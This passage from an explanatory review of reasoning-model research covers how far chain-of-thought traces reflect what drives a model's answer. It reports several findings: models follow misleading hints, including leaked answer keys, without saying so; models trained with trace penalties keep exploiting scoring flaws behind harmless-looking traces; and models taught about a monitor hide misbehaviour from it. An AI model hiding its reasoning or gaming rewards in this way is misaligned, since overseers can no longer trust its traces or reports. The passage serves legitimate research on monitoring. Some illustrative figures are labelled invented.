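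*y*\* is the model's original answer, *C* is the earlier steps, and *s* is the step. *C′* and *s′* are the altered versions of *C* and *s*. The figures below are invented and are for the re-check in the divisor trace.

| Earlier steps | Probability of 24, re-check intact | Probability of 24, re-check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Numbers changed | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |

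The score is 0.21. The model didn't need the re-check but could use it to recover from errors in the earlier text, so testing only whether the step was necessary would have missed this effect.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability of the answer by an average of half a percentage point or less. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, had more than the much smaller Nemotron.

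When the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation solved AIME problems, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed together throughout the traces. Most decorative steps were calculations, but calculations are also the most common kind of step, so this doesn't show that they are especially likely to be decorative.

Some self-verification is decorative too. In one trace, the model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142, and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", repeats the subtraction with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. Examples like this are redundant checks rather than aha moments, despite the paper's title, because the method doesn't change and there is no error to correct.

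The researchers also examined cases in which the trace contained a correct check, but the model still reached a wrong answer using altered numbers from earlier in the trace. They calculated the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at the check. With the best choice of layer, the model then gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. This suggests that the check contained usable information that the model had not been using.

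Experiments that remove steps also support the score. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average output length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. They report this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third, to 67% of the original length.

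### Redundant steps and idle steps

Both methods give low scores to many calculations, but for different reasons. A low score after resampling often means that the model would make the same calculation later if the step were removed, though it may still rely on the result. A low true-thinking score means that the model's immediate answer hardly depends on the step's content.

| Step | Resampling | True-thinking score |
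|---|---|---|
| A calculation that the model would always make | Low, because the model makes it again | Can be high, because the answer follows its numbers |
| A plan that the model hasn't carried out yet | Can be high, because other plans lead to other answers | Usually low, because the plan hasn't produced a result yet |
| A repeat of a finished calculation | Low if the answer is already certain | Low if the model ignores it, higher if it can correct earlier errors |

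In the base-16 trace, the decision to convert to decimal turned the trace towards the right answer, but it would probably get a low true-thinking score. The same problem affects any early step on a hard question. If the model can't answer correctly at that point with or without the step, altering the step changes little. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps had higher scores on average, as this problem would cause.

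The 35% figure for Kimi-K2.6 doesn't mean that the model could have skipped 35% of its steps while writing. The deletion experiment doesn't show this either, because the researchers deleted steps from finished traces, where an early plan had already shaped the remaining text.

### Whether readers can identify the important steps

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues described earlier, people picked the sentence that had influenced a later one 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. They did this poorly even though they saw what the model wrote when that sentence was missing, and their education and experience with AI made no difference. The experiment didn't measure effects on the final answer, and few of the sentences are likely to have had any, since the models always solved these problems.

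Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can identify the steps that affect the final answer. They let the model finish each trace 50 times from every step and measured how often it reached the trace's original answer. A step's advantage is the change in this probability:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer after the step}) - P(\text{original answer before it})$$

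This measure differs from the advantage used in training, which compares whole outputs. Unlike the divergence in *Thought Anchors*, it shows whether a step moved the model towards the answer or away from it, and it is unaffected by shifts among irrelevant answers. The researchers call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

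Consequential steps made up only about 1.8% of the steps in the test problems when Qwen3-1.7B ran with thinking mode off, and an even smaller share with it on. In the thinking model's correct traces, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps most often consequential. The result for calculations differs from that in *Thought Anchors*, perhaps because Du and colleagues divided traces at blank lines, so one step could contain both a plan and the calculation that followed.

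Two steps from a geometry problem illustrate how hard it is for readers to tell which steps matter. In the first, the model suspects an error in the problem setup and decides to check again, which has no effect. In the second, it suspects an error in the coordinates of point A. This step uncovers a wrong sign and raises the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%. The paper describes the two steps as indistinguishable from the text alone, but the second is more specific about where the error might be, so a careful reader might have given it more weight.

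In a systematic test of this, four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters rated the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's responses. The test also included versions of these models trained on the resampling results. The main measure was average precision, roughly the share of selected steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser selections. Random selection would score about 0.02. Because 50 rollouts give noisy estimates, even a perfect rater would score around 0.6.

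Without training, the best model did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of that maximum. Training helped much more on responses with wrong answers. The table shows the results for new questions from the same benchmarks.

| Measure | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision after training | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Share of consequential steps among the top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
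| The same share for a perfect reader | about 62% | 72% |

Some of the success on wrong answers may come from how easy the consequential step was to spot, since the model often invented a wrong answer at the end and the step that stated it was consequential. In right answers, the trained models mostly missed the consequential steps, which were the steps where the model found the solution. Larger models did little better after training, which suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps matter. But the responses came from a small model with its thinking mode off, and the models reading them were also fairly small, so stronger readers might do better.

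Du and colleagues also conclude that thinking improves accuracy mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. With thinking on, the share of responses in which a right answer was likely from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. However, they estimate this likelihood by letting the model write the rest of the trace, so a model that is likely to be right from the start may still need the trace to reach the answer.

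## Agreement between the thinking text and the final answer

Studies of whether a trace is "faithful" to the answer may be testing any of three relations:

- Consistency means that the response gives the answer that the trace reached.
- Validity means that the steps in the trace entail that answer.
- Disclosure means that the trace mentions what influenced the answer.

In this invented example, the divisor question comes with a note that gives a teacher's answer. In each row, one relation fails and the other two hold.

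| Teacher's answer | Trace | Response | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | "The teacher says 22, but adding one to each exponent gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. So it's 24." | 22 | Consistency |
| 24 | "The teacher says 24. The exponents give 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. So it's 24." | 24 | Validity |
| 24 | "Adding one to each exponent gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. So it's 24." | 24 | Disclosure, if the model would have answered 18 without the note |

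A reader can check consistency and validity from the text, but checking disclosure takes an experiment to find out what influenced the model. None of the three relations requires the answer to be right, so *Beg to Differ* (2025) separates right and wrong answers before checking whether the trace supports them. A trace can satisfy all three relations even if the model had settled on its answer before writing the trace, or if some of the steps had no effect on the answer.

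### How often the response contradicts the trace

Marjanović and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four small vision-language models. They trained the models with rewards for the right answer and format, and had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of each trace with the final answer. They then repeated the training with an extra reward for consistency between the two. The table shows the mismatch rate without and with that reward.

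| Model | CVBench (perception) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% / 12.4% | 47.0% / 54.8% | 74.9% / 55.5% | 100% / 99.9% | 96.6% / 99.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% / 8.6% | 10.8% / 9.7% | 16.1% / 15.3% | 30.2% / 5.0% | 16.5% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% / 9.1% | 25.5% / 25.0% | 10.1% / 15.1% | 32.7% / 24.1% | 31.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% / 7.4% | 15.8% / 8.3% | 9.9% / 6.5% | 16.3% / 3.4% | 12.5% / 2.5% |

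A trace also counted as a mismatch if GPT-5 couldn't find a conclusion in it. Cao and colleagues point out that small models may write incomplete or empty traces. The smallest model's 100% mismatch rate therefore probably reflects missing conclusions more than contradictions. When the trace and the final answer did not match, the final answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards only the answer. But the definition of a mismatch may explain part of the difference, because a trace without a conclusion could never be counted as right.

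A small classifier trained on GPT-5's labels provides the consistency reward. Training computes a separate advantage for each kind of reward by comparing responses within a group, as in R1-Zero's training, and then takes a weighted sum of the two advantages. Without this separation, the reward that varies more could outweigh the other.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mismatches between the trace and the final answer fell on all five benchmarks, and accuracy rose by 0.5 to 4 points. The paper says this makes the traces more faithful, but the result shows only that they match the final answers more often. A model could also earn the reward by writing a trace whose conclusion matches an answer it reached some other way.

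Larger text-only models seem to contradict their traces much less. In *First Try Matters*, researchers cut traces at a candidate answer, and the responses by R1 and Qwen3-8B almost never departed from that answer. However, those traces had all ended in the right answer, so the rate of contradiction may be higher for ordinary traces.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek, looks for mismatches between the trace and the whole response, rather than just the answer. The researchers gave R1's traces to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the response R1 should have given. They flagged R1's actual response if it differed in meaning from V3's. But R1 writes both its trace and its response, so a difference could come from V3's tendencies rather than from R1 departing from its trace.

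### Changing the trace's conclusion

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, created mismatches by changing the conclusions of traces for GPQA-Diamond and 88 factual MMLU questions to a different option. They either stated only the new conclusion (a direct edit) or added a justification written by GPT-4o-mini (a plausible edit). The model then either wrote a normal response or had to answer immediately without explaining.

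The table shows how often the answer matched the edited conclusion on GPQA-Diamond. The last column gives draft reliance, the paper's term for how often the normal and immediate answers were the same. Skywork-OR1 is the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation after further reinforcement learning.

| Model | Normal response, direct / plausible edit | Immediate answer, direct / plausible edit | Draft reliance |
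|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.1% / 19.7% | 76.8% / 39.1% | 48.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.5% / 27.2% | 71.9% / 33.5% | 68.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.3% / 54.3% | 46.7% / 60.2% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.4% / 42.8% | 40.5% / 62.6% | 67.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3% / 21.5% | 11.7% / 27.7% | 83.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 14.5% / 28.1% | 23.6% / 53.6% | 66.8% |

Writing an explanation before answering often changed the answer, so the response can involve new reasoning. In one example, a trace about Tunisia ended with option B. QwQ-32B gave B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it wrote reasons against B and gave A.

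Xiong and colleagues conclude that models follow the trace's conclusion more closely when they answer immediately. This holds on GPQA-Diamond, except for QwQ-32B with direct edits, but on MMLU answering immediately reduced agreement in 6 of the 12 comparisons.

These rates don't measure how often models give answers that differ from their own unedited traces. In an edited trace, the reasoning supports one option but the stated conclusion is another, so a model that keeps the original answer may be following the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the stated conclusion is not always a failure.

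They also found that Skywork-OR1, which was trained with reinforcement learning from a distilled model, followed the edited conclusion less often than that distilled model did. Averaged over the four conditions, the rates were 29.9% compared with 40.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and 49.6% compared with 81.8% on MMLU. The same ambiguity applies here, because reinforcement learning may have made the model rely less on its trace or made it better at rejecting a conclusion that doesn't fit the argument.

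The researchers also inserted false steps earlier in the trace, such as a restatement of the options with every letter shifted by one. A language model judged whether the continuation corrected the false step or followed it. The trace counted as faithful if its conclusion was consistent with that reaction, for example if the conclusion stayed the same after a correction. By this standard, the models were faithful 46% to 58% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. These scores may be too low, because a model that silently ignored the false step was counted as having followed it.

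The wording of the false step also affected QwQ-32B's score for shifted letters, which was 40% when the step read as ordinary reasoning and 69% when it read as a reconsideration. A phrase that announces a re-check may make a model give more weight to the text that follows.

### How the response rewrites the trace

Even when the response gives the same answer as the trace, it usually gives a different account of how the model reached it. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes traces as branching and loosely connected, and responses as linear and polished. In one of its examples, R1 has to determine whether the Fourier transform of a signal is imaginary. In the trace, R1 returns to the definition of the signal and reconsiders, writing "Wait, if the function is odd". The response starts with the definition of the transform, applies an identity and substitutes it into the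 integral, as if R1 had followed that plan from the beginning.

*When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) uses this contrast to classify texts. Its rubric counts a text as thinking if it contains backtracking, self-checking, exploration of alternatives or expressions of uncertainty. A clean, confident solution with none of these does not count. The divisor trace from the first section is therefore thinking, but a response that only explains 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 and leaves out the rejected 6 is not.

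The difference in style can affect tools that score reasoning. Zou and colleagues tested a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, on traces and responses by R1 and a Gemini model. Its scores separated the two models more clearly when it scored responses than when it scored traces. They also used it to choose 1,000 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. Choosing by the response instead of the trace gave better results on three of four benchmarks and the same result on the fourth. The gains were tiny. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 36.7%, which is one more problem solved.

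A response that omits the trace's doubts loses useful information only if those doubts reflect the model's confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first combined activations with token probabilities, the second used token probabilities alone, and the third measured how often the model wrote a consistent step when it regenerated it.

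They conclude that reasoning models express their confidence poorly, but the size of the problem depends on how that confidence is estimated. On AIME, the traces of an 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation had an average decisiveness of 0.83, while the three estimates of the model's confidence were 0.76, 0.91 and 0.73. The traces therefore sound too confident by the first and third estimates and not confident enough by the second. The wording still carries some information. QwQ-32B's decisiveness fell from 0.75 on AIME, where it was right 87% of the time, to 0.55 on a much harder expert exam, where it was right 11% of the time.

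### Whether the steps support the answer

The study by Puduppully and colleagues is the clearest test of validity because a program could check every trace. The program checked that each step used only quantities that were defined earlier and required by the problem, that the arithmetic was right, and that the trace ended with the quantity asked for. It did not check how a step combined its quantities, so a trace could pass and still give a wrong answer, though this was uncommon. On problems with 23 operations, the hardest in the test, 94% of the valid traces led to right answers, compared with 32% of the invalid ones.

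The model trained only on valid traces was given training problems with up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations, 21.4% at 22 and 31.6% at 23, the figure reported in the first section. Two further training runs gave similar shares at 23 operations, although their accuracy varied by about ten percentage points.

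A flawed trace can lead to a right answer when the error doesn't affect the final result. On problems with 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces with right answers used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the substitution left the value unchanged, and in 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error. Such coincidences are common in this test because all arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible values. Many of these right answers may therefore come from lucky errors rather than from a separate internal computation.

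Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces swapped between problems. In one test problem, a bass has 11 bones of one kind and a shark has the same number of another kind. The question is how many bones the shark has. One of these models wrote a trace about canned peas and chicken wings that ended in 0, but then correctly answered 11.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
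|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 82% accuracy with swapped traces looks less surprising given that a model that wrote no trace did better (last row). The swapped traces didn't help, even on the short problems that dominate that average. On problems with 20 or more operations, both models did little better than always answering zero.

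The shuffled traces are better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. The model trained on them wrote no traces that passed the check, but at 15 operations it was right three times as often as the model without a trace. Shuffled text still contains the right names and values, and the researchers left the end of each training trace intact, so the model probably had usable intermediate results.

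Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a trace without unnecessary steps is a sign of planning. Earlier work on the same kind of problem had interpreted such traces as planning, but its training data also contained only traces without unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

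They then gave the ordinary model familiar problem texts but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with an unnecessary step in the trace rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The paper concludes that the model doesn't reliably select the steps a question needs, but more than 96% of the correctly answered problems still had no unnecessary steps. The model had apparently learned to select the necessary steps in most cases, but also to sometimes continue towards the quantity the text usually asked for.

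Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from these models to the most capable systems. They did not measure whether a trace reflects the model's internal computation or how well a safety monitor would perform, and they accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect. They mainly warn that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may not be on harder ones.

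*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning written in ordinary language. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows by testing whether the premises contradict its negation. GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, but 24.6% of its steps did not pass. Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of questions correctly on another set, ProntoQA, but 64.3% of its steps did not pass.

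A correct step can fail to pass if the translation is faulty or the solver is unable to decide. The steps came from answers in a format the researchers specified, not from the models' hidden traces.

Hu and colleagues then had the models rewrite steps that scored too low. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 54.3% to 79.9%. But making the steps easier to verify didn't always make the answer more accurate. On LogiQA, the share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%.

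### Whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer

Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model follows the hint, they check whether it says so. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint in that study, with disclosure rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

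Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The hints were all misleading and came in six types, including a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and information from a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the traces and responses in these cases for keywords related to the hint.

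| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and response | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Response only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the response also mentioned it in only 37% of those. The share of cases with a mention only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, with DeepSeek-R1 at 23.7%. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 responses mentioned the hint. A short response may leave out most of the trace anyway, so a missing mention doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding something.

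The type of hint also affected where models mentioned it. They mentioned the professor's opinion in both the trace and the response 58.8% of the time. They usually mentioned earlier answers (72.2%) and leaked or unauthorised information (62.7%) in the trace alone. Young suggests that outcome-reward training may teach models to leave suspicious-looking information out of the response, but did not test this.

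Keyword matching probably overstates disclosure in some cases. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can occur for unrelated reasons, especially in a trace of thousands of tokens. A trace can also mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer. Keyword matching found a mention of the professor in 97.5% of the traces, but in Young's companion study, which used a language model as a judge, only 53.9% counted as faithful for this type of hint. Keyword matching can also understate disclosure by missing a paraphrase.

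Another weakness is that Young counted a model as influenced whenever it gave the hint's wrong answer. The sample may therefore include cases where the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the hint leaves out nothing that affected the answer.

### When the model needs its trace

Hint experiments may give too pessimistic a picture of monitoring, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. It has to write out some of its reasoning when a task takes more steps than it can complete internally. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Puduppully and colleagues, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor on these tasks.

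The swapped-trace models fit this explanation. They could solve short problems while writing about something else, but their accuracy collapsed on long ones. Puduppully and colleagues add that a necessary trace can still be wrong, so a monitor may find an invalid derivation in the text the model relied on.

Training can also reduce disclosure. In their review, Puduppully and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised bad reasoning in traces during reinforcement learning. The models kept exploiting flaws in the scoring, but their traces looked harmless. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) found that, even without a penalty, models trained on documents that described a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of the trace.
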